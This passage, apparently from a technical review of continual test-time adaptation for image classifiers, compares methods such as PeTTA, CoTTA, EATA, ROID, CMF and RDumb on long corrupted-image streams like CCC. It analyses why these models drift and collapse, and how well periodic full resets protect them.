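The student also minimizes an *anchor loss*, the cross-entropy between the frozen source model's predictions and its own. This loss keeps the student's outputs similar to the source model's and has the same strength at every step.

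Hoang and colleagues tested these parts separately on ImageNet-C. The table gives the average error over twenty visits, in per cent.

| Version | Average error |
|---|---|
| Plain teacher | 93.4 |
| With a fixed distance penalty | 92.9 |
| With the adaptive penalty | 92.7 |
| With the adaptive penalty and update rate | 75.7 |
| With the anchor loss only | 68.1 |
| With the adaptive penalty and anchor loss | 62.0 |
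| Complete PeTTA | 60.5 |

The anchor loss accounts for most of the improvement. With the anchor loss and the adaptive penalty in place, slowing the teacher's updates adds only 1.5 points. PeTTA's stability on this dataset therefore depends more on a fixed reference model than on careful averaging.

The version without the anchor loss also shows a danger in slowing the teacher. Its error rose from 64.8% to 75.8% over the first four visits, then stayed between 75% and 78% for the other sixteen. This would be expected if $\bar\gamma$ had approached 1 and the teacher had almost stopped changing. Hoang and colleagues did see $\bar\gamma$ saturate in versions of PeTTA with parts missing. A teacher that barely changes cannot get much worse, but it also cannot improve much if the student recovers.

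PeTTA has fairly modest requirements, namely a frozen copy of the source model and feature statistics from clean images, which can be unlabelled. Using a quarter of the clean ImageNet images for these statistics raised the error from 60.5% to 61.4%. The error stayed between 60.5% and 62.4% when the maximum strength of the distance penalty varied from 1 to 100.

### PeTTA on long streams

When Hoang and colleagues extended the recurring streams from twenty visits to forty, PeTTA's average error barely changed, at 22.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 61.0% on ImageNet-C. That is encouraging, but a method can look stable for many visits before it fails. On ImageNet-C, the error of TRIBE, another self-training method, rose from 63.6% to 79.8% over ten visits, still below the frozen model's 82.0%, but reached 96.5% by the twelfth.

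They also ran PeTTA for 80,000 steps, or 5.1 million images, on one CCC stream and reported its error in twelve successive windows. PeTTA's error stayed between 62% and 68%, while the frozen model's was 83% or 84%. RoTTA was already worse than the frozen model in the second window, and its error reached a rounded 100% in the sixth.

Lim and colleagues tested PeTTA on all three levels of CCC. The table shows mean accuracies in per cent, next to the statistics-only results of Press and colleagues.

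| | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline, Lim and colleagues | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| PeTTA, Lim and colleagues | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 |
| Statistics-only adaptation, Press and colleagues | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |

PeTTA beat the frozen model at every level, unlike RPL and RoTTA. But like SAR, it scored lower than statistics-only adaptation, by more than 5 points on the first two levels.

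Lim and colleagues also found a much smaller gain over the frozen model than Hoang and colleagues did in their own test. The gain was 5.7 points on CCC-Medium, compared with about 19 points on Hoang and colleagues' stream, where the frozen model scored 17%. Hoang and colleagues used a single run and, for their ImageNet experiments, newer pretrained ResNet-50 weights, either of which could explain part of the difference. Both results suggest that PeTTA stays above the frozen baseline for millions of images.

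### Teachers at two speeds

A system could keep two running averages, one fast and one slow. With $\alpha$ at 0.999 and 0.9999, their half-lives would be 693 and 6,931 steps. Both would eventually follow a student that stayed wrong, so a slower average would delay the drift without limiting how far it goes.

Iftee, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *SloMo-Fast*, take a different approach, despite the name. Their fast teacher is a running average of the student, but their slow teacher learns by gradient descent. The two work together as follows:

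1. The fast teacher extracts features from each image. For every class, a queue stores features from images that have low-entropy predictions and pass a second test based on altered copies, as in DeYO.
2. The method averages each queue into a *prototype*, a typical feature vector for the class. Features with lower entropy count for more.
3. The slow teacher adjusts its batch-normalisation layers to bring its own features closer to the matching prototypes. Another loss encourages confident predictions that vary across classes, and random restoration returns some weights to their source values.
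4. The student trains on the predictions of both teachers. The system's output is the sum of the student's and the slow teacher's predictions.

The prototypes are meant to preserve what the model learned in earlier conditions, so that it doesn't have to start again when fog returns. But the fast teacher assigns each feature to a class. If it consistently labels cyclists as cars, their features enter the "car" queue and the slow teacher learns the same mistake. Filtering and restoration may slow this process, but the method still depends on predicted labels.

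Iftee and colleagues report a mean error of 34.7% across eleven test settings, at least 1.5% better than competing methods. One setting, Cyclic-TTA, repeats groups of corruptions to test whether the model remembers them. But an average over settings can't show whether accuracy was falling at the end of each stream. The five datasets they list don't include CCC, and one of them, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 images, which is less than one half-life of a teacher with $\alpha = 0.999$. These results therefore leave open whether the second teacher prevents collapse or postpones it. A better test of what the second teacher contributes would be to run the method on CCC with and without the random restoration, measuring accuracy in windows.

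## Pulling weights back toward the source at every step

Limiting how far the student moves from the source weights would also limit how far its teacher moves. Four methods try to do this by pulling the model partway back at every step. CoTTA returns a few randomly chosen weights to their source values, and PETAL returns the ones that seem to matter least. EATA penalises changes to the weights that matter most, and ROID mixes a small share of the source value into every weight.

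### Random restoration and mixing

CoTTA restores weights after the student's gradient step. For every weight, the method draws a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, and it restores the weights that drew a 1:

$$W \leftarrow M \odot W_0 + (1-M) \odot W .$$

Here $W$ is the student's weights, $W_0$ is the source weights, $M$ is the draws, and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Restoration affects the teacher only through the teacher's running average of the student's weights.

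Wang and colleagues worried that, after a run of hard images, a model would keep reinforcing its own mistakes even when easier images returned. They also wanted to train every weight in the network, not just Tent's scales and shifts, and they argue that restoration makes this possible without collapse. Their paper gives $p = 0.01$ for all experiments, which restores 1% of the weights per step. The 0.1% mentioned earlier comes from Press and colleagues' description of CoTTA.

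ROID, which Marsden, Döbler and Yang introduced in 2024, moves every weight a little instead of moving a few weights all the way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 .$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, for example, each weight moves 1% of the way back to its source value $\theta_0$ at every step. The formula resembles the teacher's update, but the source weights never change, and the mixed model is the one that trains on the next batch.

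A simplified derivation shows how far these rules let a weight drift. Suppose that every gradient step pushes a weight by the same amount $g$ in the same direction, and let $d$ be its distance from the source value. After one step with random restoration, the expected distance is $(1-p)(d+g)$. The weight settles where this equals $d$, which gives

$$d = g\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

With mixing, the distance after one step is $\alpha(d+g)$, so the weight settles at $d = g\,\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

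| Rule | Weight settles at | Steps to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration, $p = 0.001$ | 999$g$ | 693 |
| Restoration, $p = 0.01$ | 99$g$ | 69 |
| Mixing, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 99$g$ | 69 |
| No pull | no limit (117,000$g$ after a CCC run) | – |

The two published values of $p$ therefore differ tenfold in how much drift they allow.

Random restoration keeps to these distances only on average. At $p = 0.001$, about 5% of the weights have not been restored for more than 3,000 steps, and a steady push would have carried them more than 3,000$g$ from the source. Mixing gives a firmer limit, because if no step moves the weights by more than a length $G$, then with $\alpha = 0.99$ their distance from the source can never exceed 99$G$. The gradient clipping described earlier allowed a movement of 0.001 per step, so adding mixing would keep the total distance below 0.1 however long the stream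 ran.

Useful learning also pushes the weights steadily in one direction, though. If fog lasts all morning, the same gradient direction may be right for hundreds of steps, and the pull toward the source weights opposes it just as it opposes drift toward predicting "car".

The assumption of a constant push also fails for CoTTA. Under it, even at $p = 0.001$, a weight gets 99.9% of the way to its limit in about 6,900 steps, but CoTTA's accuracy was still declining at the end of CIN-C's 11,700 steps. Either the pushes grew or changed direction, or errors increased while the weights stayed about the same distance from the source.

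### Using importance to decide what to hold

EATA and PETAL both treat weights differently according to their *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to a small change in one weight. The estimate is the squared derivative of a label's log-probability with respect to the weight, averaged over images. A weight with Fisher information near zero can change a lot before any prediction changes much.

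If the labels follow the model's own probabilities, the Fisher information of a class's shift in the traffic classifier with one shift per class is $p_c(1-p_c)$, averaged over the images. For the two foggy cyclists, this is 0.22 for the "car" shift and 0.11 for the "pedestrian" shift. By this measure the "pedestrian" shift matters half as much, because the model gives that class little probability on either image.

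EATA adds a penalty to ETA's weighted entropy:

$$\beta \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2 ,$$

where $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, which the method computes once, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. Press and colleagues used the default of $\beta = 2{,}000$ and a learning rate of $\eta = 0.00025$. The penalty then pulls a weight back by $2\eta\beta F_i d$ per step, and with these settings $2\eta\beta$ happens to equal 1. Under the same steady push as before, the weight therefore settles at $d = g/F_i$. If $F_i$ is 0.01, that is 100$g$, about as tight as mixing with $\alpha = 0.99$. If $F_i$ is 0.0001, it is 10,000$g$, and the weight takes some 6,900 steps to get halfway there.

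Brahma and Rai, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), use Fisher information in nearly the opposite way. EATA holds important weights near the source and lets the others roam. Their method, PETAL, lets the weights that matter for the current batch keep their new values and sends the others back, so as to preserve what the model has recently learned. PETAL keeps CoTTA's teacher, student and altered copies, but replaces the random draw with a rule:

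$$M_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_i < \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At each step, the method sets the threshold $\gamma$ so that the 3% of weights with the lowest $F_i$ return to their source values. It estimates $F_i$ by squaring the gradient of the whole batch's objective, which takes little computation but gives only a rough estimate. If one image's gradient for a weight is +0.3 and another's is −0.3, they cancel, and the estimated $F_i$ is zero even though both predictions depend on that weight.

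PETAL also uses a penalty, based on the mean and variance of each weight, which it records along the optimiser's path during source training. The penalty is each weight's squared distance from its mean, divided by its variance, so weights that barely moved in training are the hardest to move at test time. The variances cannot be computed from the finished model alone.

The restoration rule and the penalty may work against each other. The objective that determines $F_i$ includes the penalty, whose gradient grows as a weight moves away from its source value. A weight that has drifted far therefore tends to be rated important and left unrestored, so only the penalty pulls it back. Random restoration eventually resets every weight.

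### What restoration adds on short streams

On Wang and colleagues' stream of fifteen CIFAR-10 corruptions, random restoration lowered CoTTA's mean error from 17.4% to 16.2%. Almost all of the gain came after the first five corruptions. The two versions differed by an average of 0.1 points over those five, and restoration lowered the error by an average of 1.8 points over the other ten. On the contrast corruption, CoTTA without restoration had a higher error than the Tent version with resets. Restoration cut CoTTA's error by 3 points to 10.6%, which was lower than Tent's.

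We would expect this if restoration clears accumulated errors. But the component test used only one order of corruptions, with noise first and mild corruptions such as brightness later. Source weights suit mild corruptions better, so restoration might have helped there even without accumulated errors. Running the same test in reverse order would distinguish the two explanations.

Choosing the weights by importance made little difference. Brahma and Rai ran PETAL with both kinds of restoration on the same streams and got these mean errors in per cent.

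| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 16.29 | 32.48 |
| PETAL with random restoration | 16.16 | 31.62 |
| PETAL with importance-guided restoration | 15.95 | 31.46 |

The guided rule's gains of about 0.2 points are probably real, since they exceed the variation between five repeated runs (at most 0.04 points), but they are too small to matter to most users.

Wang and colleagues ran a longer test on street scenes, where the model labels every pixel. The source model was trained on ordinary driving footage, and the test stream repeated 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow ten times. The model took one step per image, for a total of 16,000 steps, more than in CIN-C. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. In snow, CoTTA scored 59.7% in both the first and the tenth round, while Tent fell from 57.3% to 47.8% and the frozen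 model stayed at 57.8%. CoTTA's scores were similarly stable in the other three conditions. The experiment did not test CoTTA without restoration, so the teacher might explain some or all of this stability.

### The four methods on CCC

Lim and colleagues ran all of these methods on CCC with a ResNet-50, and Press and colleagues ran two of them. The table also includes CMF, an extension of ROID. The figures are mean accuracies in per cent over nine runs.

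| | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Press and colleagues* | | | |
| Frozen baseline | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Statistics-only adaptation | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| *Lim and colleagues* | | | |
| Frozen baseline | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| PETAL | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.65 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.82 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
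| CMF | 49.3 | 40.6 | 0.89 |

In both groups' experiments, CoTTA was about half as accurate as the frozen model on the first two levels. It scored between 16.0% and 19.3% in all nine of Lim and colleagues' runs on CCC-Easy, so one or two unlucky orderings don't explain the poor average. On CCC-Hard, however, it scored slightly above the frozen model in seven of their nine runs.

The same method's accuracy rose on their stream of four repeating corruptions, from 18.8% on the first visit to 37.2% on the twentieth. That stream has 400,000 images, about a twentieth as many as a CCC run.

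PETAL beat CoTTA on CIN-C by 37.3% to 35.5%, but with the same code it did far worse than CoTTA on CCC-Easy. This might be because drifted weights tend to escape restoration, but the results don't isolate the effect of the restoration rule. Running PETAL with random restoration on CCC would show whether the rule caused the reversal.

Comparing EATA with ETA gives a cleaner test of the penalty, because ETA is the same method without it. In Press and colleagues' experiments, adding the penalty raised accuracy by 6.8 points on CCC-Easy, 34.3 on CCC-Medium and 8.5 on CCC-Hard. EATA also beat statistics-only adaptation at every level there, which SAR and PeTTA did not do in Lim and colleagues' experiments. EATA's learned scales and shifts therefore improved accuracy, at least on this network. On the shorter CIN-C, the penalty lowered accuracy by 2 points, because it also slows useful adaptation.

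Press and colleagues tested EATA on nine networks. On CCC-Hard, it was more accurate than the frozen model for all six convolutional networks but less accurate for all three transformers. It reduced the standard vision transformer's accuracy from 22.0% to 8.6%. On CCC-Medium, that was the only network EATA made worse, lowering its accuracy from 42.0% to 38.5%. On CIN-C, EATA raised the same transformer's accuracy from 40.1% to 44.4%, so a test on that benchmark alone would have missed the problem.

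Doubling $\beta$ to strengthen the penalty made the transformer much worse, as described earlier, possibly because of overshooting. In plain gradient descent, the penalty multiplies a weight's displacement by $1 - 2\eta\beta F_i$ at each step, which is $1 - F_i$ with the settings above. An $F_i$ of 0.5 halves the displacement, but an $F_i$ of 2.5 gives a factor of −1.5, which moves the weight to the other side of its source value and farther away than before. This overshooting grows the displacement whenever $F_i$ exceeds 2, and doubling $\beta$ lowers that threshold to 1. Momentum changes these values but not the principle. This explanation is a guess, but printing the Fisher values for that transformer would quickly confirm it or rule it out.

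### EATA's two scores on CCC-Hard

Published results for EATA on CCC-Hard disagree about whether it collapses on this network. Press and colleagues measured 8.7%, which would make it a sound method, but Lim and colleagues measured 0.82%, with eight of nine runs below the frozen model.

Different data alone is unlikely to explain this, because the groups' frozen models differ by only 0.2 points at this level. On the other streams, EATA did better in Lim and colleagues' code than in Press and colleagues', by 1.3 points on CCC-Easy, 3.8 on CCC-Medium and 6.0 on CIN-C.

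A weaker penalty would produce much the same pattern. With the weaker penalty that Press and colleagues tried ($\beta = 100$), EATA did worse on CCC-Hard but gained 4.9 points on CIN-C and 1.1 on CCC-Medium, and lost only 0.5 on CCC-Easy. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, the penalty hardly helped on CCC-Hard, where ETA scored 0.32% without it.

Even if both groups used the same $\beta$, one penalty can be weaker, because $\beta$ is multiplied by the Fisher information. According to Press and colleagues, EATA's official code computes the Fisher information on 2,000 clean ImageNet validation images. They objected that a test-time method should not have access to such images, and used the first 2,000 images of the test stream instead. A model is usually more confident on clean images, and confident predictions give low Fisher values. For example, $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.24 for a probability of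 60% but about 0.01 for 99%. If Lim and colleagues followed the official code, their penalty was probably weaker than Press and colleagues' at the same $\beta$.

Other differences could contribute, including the two versions of ETA's running average described earlier. A direct test would run one implementation twice on CCC-Hard, once with each set of Fisher values. Until then, it is safer for anyone adopting EATA to assume that its stability depends on how the Fisher values are computed, and to check the size of the penalty term as well as the value of $\beta$.

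### Fixed and moving reference weights

In Lim and colleagues' experiments, ROID was the only one of these methods to stay clearly above the frozen ResNet-50 at all three levels. On CCC-Hard, its nine runs scored between 8.7% and 17.1%, all above the 6.8% that Press and colleagues measured for statistics-only adaptation.

ROID's results may not be due to the mixing alone, because it also weights samples to keep predictions diverse and corrects its predictions for class frequencies. On a vision transformer, its mean accuracy on CCC-Hard was 14.3%, slightly below the frozen model's 14.8%. The spread between runs was 8.2 points, so some runs must have fallen well below the frozen model. But on CCC-Medium, ROID improved the same transformer's accuracy by more than 10 points.

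Lee and Chang's CMF (continual momentum filtering, 2024) also updates the reference weights. It does this from the adapting model, much like a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. Unlike a fixed source model, the reference can then retain what the adapting model has learned about fog.

A moving reference also weakens the limit on drift. Take a simplified version in which the model moves 1% of the way towards the reference at each step, and the reference moves 0.01% of the way towards the model. Under a steady push $g$, the model soon runs about 98$g$ ahead of the reference, and then both keep going. By the end of a CCC run the model is about 1,240$g$ from the source, compared with 99$g$ for a fixed reference. (A further pull from the source weights on the reference itself would bring back a limit, though a looser one.)

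The scores fit this trade-off. On the four repeating corruptions, CMF reached 39.4% by the twentieth visit and ROID reached 38.0%. The two were nearly level on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium. On CCC-Hard, however, CMF's reference weights stopped keeping the model near a useful state. CMF scored 0.89% there, with eight of nine runs below the frozen model, and 1.8% with the vision transformer.

### Why a limit on distance does not limit the error

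A model can stay within its permitted distance from the source weights and still fail. Suppose a traffic classifier distinguishes only cars from cyclists. It computes the "car" logit minus the "cyclist" logit and adds a shift $s$, the only number it can adjust. On a clear day, every batch contains one car and one cyclist, and with $s = 0$ the classifier labels both correctly with 90% confidence.

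An entropy step of size 1 moves $s$ by the average of $\ell\,p(1-p)$, where $\ell$ is an image's logit difference, including the shift, and $p$ is its probability of "car". This average is at most 0.224, so mixing with $\alpha = 0.99$ guarantees that $s$ stays below about 22. But the model misclassifies the cyclist as a "car" once $s$ passes 2.2, so the bound is ten times too loose to prevent the error.

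Suppose fog has pushed $s$ up to 3 and clear weather then returns. The table shows the two forces on the shift at various values.

| Shift $s$ | Cyclist's probability of "car" | Push from entropy | Pull from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 45% | +0.006 | −0.020 |
| 3 | 69% | +0.100 | −0.031 |
| 5.55 | 97% | +0.056 | −0.056 |
| 8 | 99.7% | +0.009 | −0.080 |

At a shift of 2, the pull is stronger than the push, so the model returns to normal. The push is stronger at a shift of 3, and $s$ rises until the two balance at 5.55. The model then classifies the cyclist as a car with 97% confidence, even in clear weather, for as long as the same batches arrive, because each gradient restores the 1% of the shift that the pull removes. The pull would reduce a shift of 8, but only to 5.55.

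A full reset would set $s$ to 0, where the pushes from the two images cancel and the model stays correct. A pull of more than about 3.4% per step would also free the model, as would keeping the original pull and making the gradient steps a tenth as large. The last two remedies strengthen the pull relative to the push, but they would also limit how much the model could usefully learn from the fog.

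Deep networks have far more ways to get stuck, and random restoration leaves source weights next to weights changed by thousands of steps of adaptation. Weights that worked together in the source model may not work when only some of them are restored, so restoring half of them doesn't necessarily halve the error.

Some of Lim and colleagues' results look like this kind of trap. When they combined ROID with COME, the alternative entropy loss described earlier, on the four repeating corruptions, accuracy was 5.0% on the first visit and 0.08% on each of the other nineteen. That is four correct answers in 5,000, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer for every image. If ROID's mixing stayed switched on, it failed to restore the model in about 5,900 steps.

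A numerical failure could produce the same score, because a model whose weights have become undefined also tends to give one answer for every input. Averaging an undefined number with a source weight gives another undefined number, so mixing could not repair this failure either, but replacing the weights outright would.

When Lim and colleagues returned all the adapted weights to their source values every 1,000 steps on CCC-Hard, CMF's accuracy rose from 0.89% to 15.0% and EATA's from 0.82% to 11.1%.

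## Resetting the whole model at fixed intervals

Press and colleagues proposed this kind of reset in a method called RDumb. It uses ETA's filter and gradient step unchanged, but returns all the adapted weights to their source values after every 1,000 steps. The model then adapts from the beginning. With batches of 64, each interval covers 64,000 images, which takes about 36 minutes at 30 frames a second or about 18 hours at one frame a second. A CCC run contains about 117 intervals.

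### What a reset has to restore

ETA changes only the scales and shifts of a ResNet-50's batch-normalisation layers. According to Lim and colleagues, these make up 53,100 of the network's 25.5 million parameters, so a copy of their source values takes about 0.2 megabytes. RDumb recomputes means and variances on every batch, so it has no stored statistics to restore. A system that stores running means and variances would have to restore them too.

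It is easy to forget to reset the optimiser along with the weights. With a momentum of 0.9, each step repeats nine-tenths of the one before. If a reset leaves the momentum in place, the old gradients push the restored weights about as far as nine more steps would have. Adam, another common optimiser, also stores the recent size of each gradient. A collapsed model produces almost no gradient, so if this record is kept, Adam's steps after the reset would be somewhat too large until the record adjusted to the new gradients.

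ETA's similarity test also stores state, because it compares each prediction with a running average of earlier ones. Suppose this average is the plain mean of all earlier predictions, and the model predicted only "geyser" for the last 500 of its first 1,000 steps. If the reset does not clear the mean, "geyser" still makes up a quarter of it 1,000 steps later. Any other class could then grow to about 1.25% of predictions before the filter started to reject it, instead of 0.16%.

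Other methods carry more state through a reset. If a reset restores only the student, a teacher with $\alpha = 0.999$ continues to label images using its old weights, whose contribution takes 693 steps to halve. RoTTA's memory stores images under labels that the old model predicted, and CMF's moving reference contains what the old model learned. Press and colleagues' formula for RDumb covers only the weights, and they built much of their released model code on the code for Tent and EATA. Anyone adding resets to a different method therefore has to work out which state to reset for that method.

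An experiment by Lim and colleagues suggests that state left over after a reset can greatly reduce accuracy. They tested a variant of ROID that reset part of the network every 1,000 steps and also pulled the weights towards an average of earlier adapted weights, which the resets did not erase. On CCC-Easy it scored 16.0%, less than half of what the frozen model usually gets. ROID with plain full resets at the same interval scored 49.6%. With an interval of 20,000 steps, the variant scored 49.8%. Lim and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the surviving average is a plausible cause.

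### How often to reset

The most frequent schedule resets the model after every batch or every image. *REALM* (2024) calls this *episodic* adaptation, as opposed to *online* adaptation, in which updates accumulate. MEMO (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2022) adapts the model to a single image and altered copies of it, then discards the update before the next image. Press and colleagues explain that MEMO resets because it overfits to that one image, not to prevent collapse on a long stream.

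With episodic adaptation, no learned error can pass from one image to the next, but nothing useful can either. Tent classifies each batch before learning from it, so a reset after every batch would erase each update before it had affected any prediction. What remained would be statistics-only adaptation. An episodic method has to update first and classify afterwards, with very little data to learn from. Press and colleagues report that ordinary Tent beats episodic Tent, and that with batches of 64, statistics-only adaptation, Tent and ETA all beat MEMO. (The comparisons with Tent must come from short runs, since ordinary Tent collapses on long ones.)

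To find a better interval, they ran ETA on the four ImageNet-C corruptions reserved for tuning, at the highest severity. They joined the four in every possible order and repeated each sequence until the model had seen 750,000 images. The last column of the table comes from a calculation explained below.

| Steps between resets | Measured accuracy | Calculated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
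| 250 | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 500 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 1,000 | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| 1,500 | 46.5% | 47.1% |
| 2,000 | 46.4% | 47.2% |

Resetting works because ETA needs only about 200 steps to reach its best accuracy on a single corruption, and accuracy later declines more slowly than it rose. The calculation assumes that accuracy climbs linearly for 200 steps after each reset and then stays at its peak. With a climb of 8 points to a peak of 47.6%, the calculated averages match the first four measurements to within 0.1 points. For reset intervals of 1,500 and 2,000 steps, they are 0.6 and 0.8 points too high, presumably because real accuracy declines after its peak.

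With resets every 125 steps, the model's accuracy is still rising throughout the interval. At 1,000 steps, this initial rise lowers average accuracy by only 0.8 points, so a longer interval could add little. Shortening the interval from 1,000 to 500 steps lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in this test, but it would halve how long an error can last, to 18 minutes at 30 frames a second. Someone more worried about bad episodes than about average accuracy might well accept that loss.

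The test is less informative about how much damage resets prevent, because its streams were only as long as CIN-C, on which ETA did not collapse even without resets. On the same tuning corruptions, EATA with a weak penalty and no resets scored 47.1%, slightly above ETA with the best reset interval. The best interval probably also depends on how long each condition lasts. If each held-out corruption had the usual 50,000 images, it lasted 781 steps, which is close to the best interval.

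### Scores on the long benchmark

In Press and colleagues' experiments, RDumb scored 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6% at the three levels of CCC. It beat statistics-only adaptation by 6.7, 11.0 and 2.8 points, and EATA by 1.1, 3.5 and 0.9 points. It also beat the other methods they tested on a stream built from ImageNet-3DCC, a set of twelve corruptions that account for the distances between objects.

Lim and colleagues reran RDumb in their own code and got 49.5%, 39.4% and 9.8%, within half a point of the original at every level. Frequent resets both improved the result and made it easier to reproduce. Without resets, the two groups' results for ETA differ by 18 points on CCC-Medium, because ETA collapsed in only one group's code. The collapse apparently takes more than 1,000 steps to develop, so RDumb resets the model before it happens.

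Lim and colleagues also added the same resets to four other methods on a ResNet-50. The table shows each method's accuracy with resets, in per cent, followed in brackets by the change from its accuracy without them.

| | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA (RDumb) | 49.5 (+6.2) | 39.4 (+20.4) | 9.8 (+9.5) |
| EATA | 50.0 (+0.4) | 39.9 (+0.7) | 11.1 (+10.3) |
| CMF | 49.0 (−0.3) | 39.9 (−0.7) | 15.0 (+14.2) |
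| ROID | 49.7 (−0.2) | 40.1 (−0.4) | 15.4 (+2.9) |
| PeTTA | 36.8 (−0.1) | 22.4 (−0.3) | 5.8 (−0.2) |

Resets produced large gains only where the method had collapsed or done badly without them. Where it was already stable, they changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction, so using them as a safeguard risks little accuracy.

The vision transformer gained more. ETA alone scored below the frozen transformer at every level, but with resets it scored 60.0%, 50.5% and 23.3%, compared with 54.9%, 41.7% and 14.8% for the frozen model. On CCC-Hard, resets raised ROID's score from 14.3% to 25.7% and cut the spread between its runs from 8.2 points to 1.4. The smaller spread matters to anyone who will deploy the system once and can't choose the best of several runs.

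### What a fixed interval guarantees

Let $s_t$ stand for everything the system carries into step $t$: weights, optimiser state, averages and memories. Each step computes a new state from the old one and the current batch $x_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t).$$

If the system returns to the source state $s_0$ every $T$ steps, each prediction depends only on the batches since the last reset, and there are at most $T$ of these. RDumb resets every 1,000 steps, so no learned error can last longer than that. This limit holds for any network and any stream, however long, provided the reset restores the whole state.

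The guarantee does not limit how far accuracy can fall within an interval. In the earlier example with two cyclists, the source model took only three steps to start classifying both as cars. If the same batch kept arriving, a reset every 1,000 steps would restore the correct answer for the near cyclist for two or three batches, and the model would then be wrong for the rest of the interval.

Lim and colleagues ran ROID on ViT-Tiny, a very small vision transformer, and it scored 0.10% on CCC-Hard both with and without resets, no better than random guessing. They attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but ETA with resets reached 4.5% on the same network. Either ROID failed almost as soon as each interval began, or the runs had a numerical fault that came back after every reset.

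The guarantee also doesn't keep average accuracy above the frozen baseline. Press and colleagues tested RDumb on nine networks, and on CCC-Medium it beat the frozen model on all of them. But on CCC-Hard it scored 8.0% on a Swin transformer, which applies attention within small windows of the image, while the frozen version scored 9.3%. On MaxViT, another transformer, both scored 22.0%. By their own definition, RDumb collapsed on the Swin network, although they describe it as a method that avoids collapse. EATA scored 8.6% on the Swin network, so its penalty didn't prevent the loss either.

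The Swin transformer has no batch normalisation to improve its accuracy immediately after a reset. If the first few hundred steps on very hard images do harm, a shorter interval or a lower learning rate might help. The published average does not show when in each interval the Swin transformer lost accuracy. A plot of accuracy against steps since the last reset, averaged over all intervals in a run, would show this.

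Resets also make a finite test more informative, which partly answers Kerssies and colleagues' doubts about fixed-length experiments. A complete reset starts every interval from the same state, so a builder only needs to know how the system behaves over 1,000 steps in each kind of condition it will meet, though a new kind of weather would require new tests. If accuracy stayed above the frozen baseline in all 117 intervals of a CCC run, and those intervals were a fair random sample of future conditions, the true share of bad intervals would be below about 2.5% with 95% confidence.

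### What a full reset costs

A reset discards useful learning along with the errors. Lim and colleagues measured the immediate effect on CCC-Hard by comparing RDumb's average accuracy over the ten batches before each reset with that over the ten batches after. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 points, and the rest raised it by an average of 4.32 points. Since RDumb's accuracy over the whole benchmark was 9.8%, the harmful resets must have happened when the model was doing better than usual.

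By these figures, the average reset lowered accuracy by about 2 points over the next ten batches. This comparison leaves out the main benefit of resetting, which comes later in the interval. Without any resets, ETA scored 0.32% on the same benchmark, so the resets gained many times more accuracy than they lost.

After a reset that lowered accuracy, the model needed an average of 214 batches, or about 7.6 minutes at 30 frames a second, to regain the best accuracy of the ten batches before the reset. This is close to the 200 steps that ETA took to reach its peak in the earlier tests. Recovery seems to take up about 9% of all steps rather than the 20% that Lim and colleagues conclude, because they measured the delay only after resets that lowered accuracy.

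The figure of 214 may also overstate the typical delay. It counts the full 1,000 batches whenever the model had not recovered by the next reset. If that happened after one harmful reset in five, those cases alone would contribute 200 of the 214 batches. The recovery target is also demanding, because the best of ten batches of 64 images is partly luck. Even a reset that changed nothing would appear to need a few dozen batches of recovery.

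The harm from resets is easiest to see on a stream where the model would have been fine without them. When Lim and colleagues repeated four corruptions with random switches between them, each visit to the four took about 310 steps, so a reset fell in roughly every third visit. ETA with resets had an accuracy of 36.2% on the third visit, 30.9% on the fourth and 35.2% on the fifth, and similar dips followed for the rest of the run. Over twenty visits, resets lowered its average accuracy from 35.3% to 34.3%. ETA without resets declined slowly, by about a point from its best visit to its last, so resets might have improved the average on a longer stream.

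The timing of resets can also matter. On one ordering of CCC-Hard with regular corruption durations, resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. When the durations varied at random, ROID scored 16.5% without resets and 16.0% with them. Resets helped ETA on both streams, raising its accuracy from 0.4% to 9.5% on the regular one and from 1.8% to 11.9% on the irregular one. Fixed resets can therefore still help when corruption durations are irregular, but the irregularity can remove their advantage for a method that already performs relatively well without them.

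Resets tend to help more as a stream goes on. *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares RPL and EATA on CCC with and without resets. Both methods were more accurate with resets, and the gap widened later in the run. This makes sense if each reset does about the same harm while the damage without resets keeps growing.

### The case for keeping it simple

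Press and colleagues argue that a model adapts less well when it must also minimise a second loss that keeps it near its source weights. RDumb protects the model by resetting it instead, so it learns as fast as ETA between resets. On CIN-C, RDumb scored 46.5%, compared with 43.8% for ETA and 41.8% for EATA.

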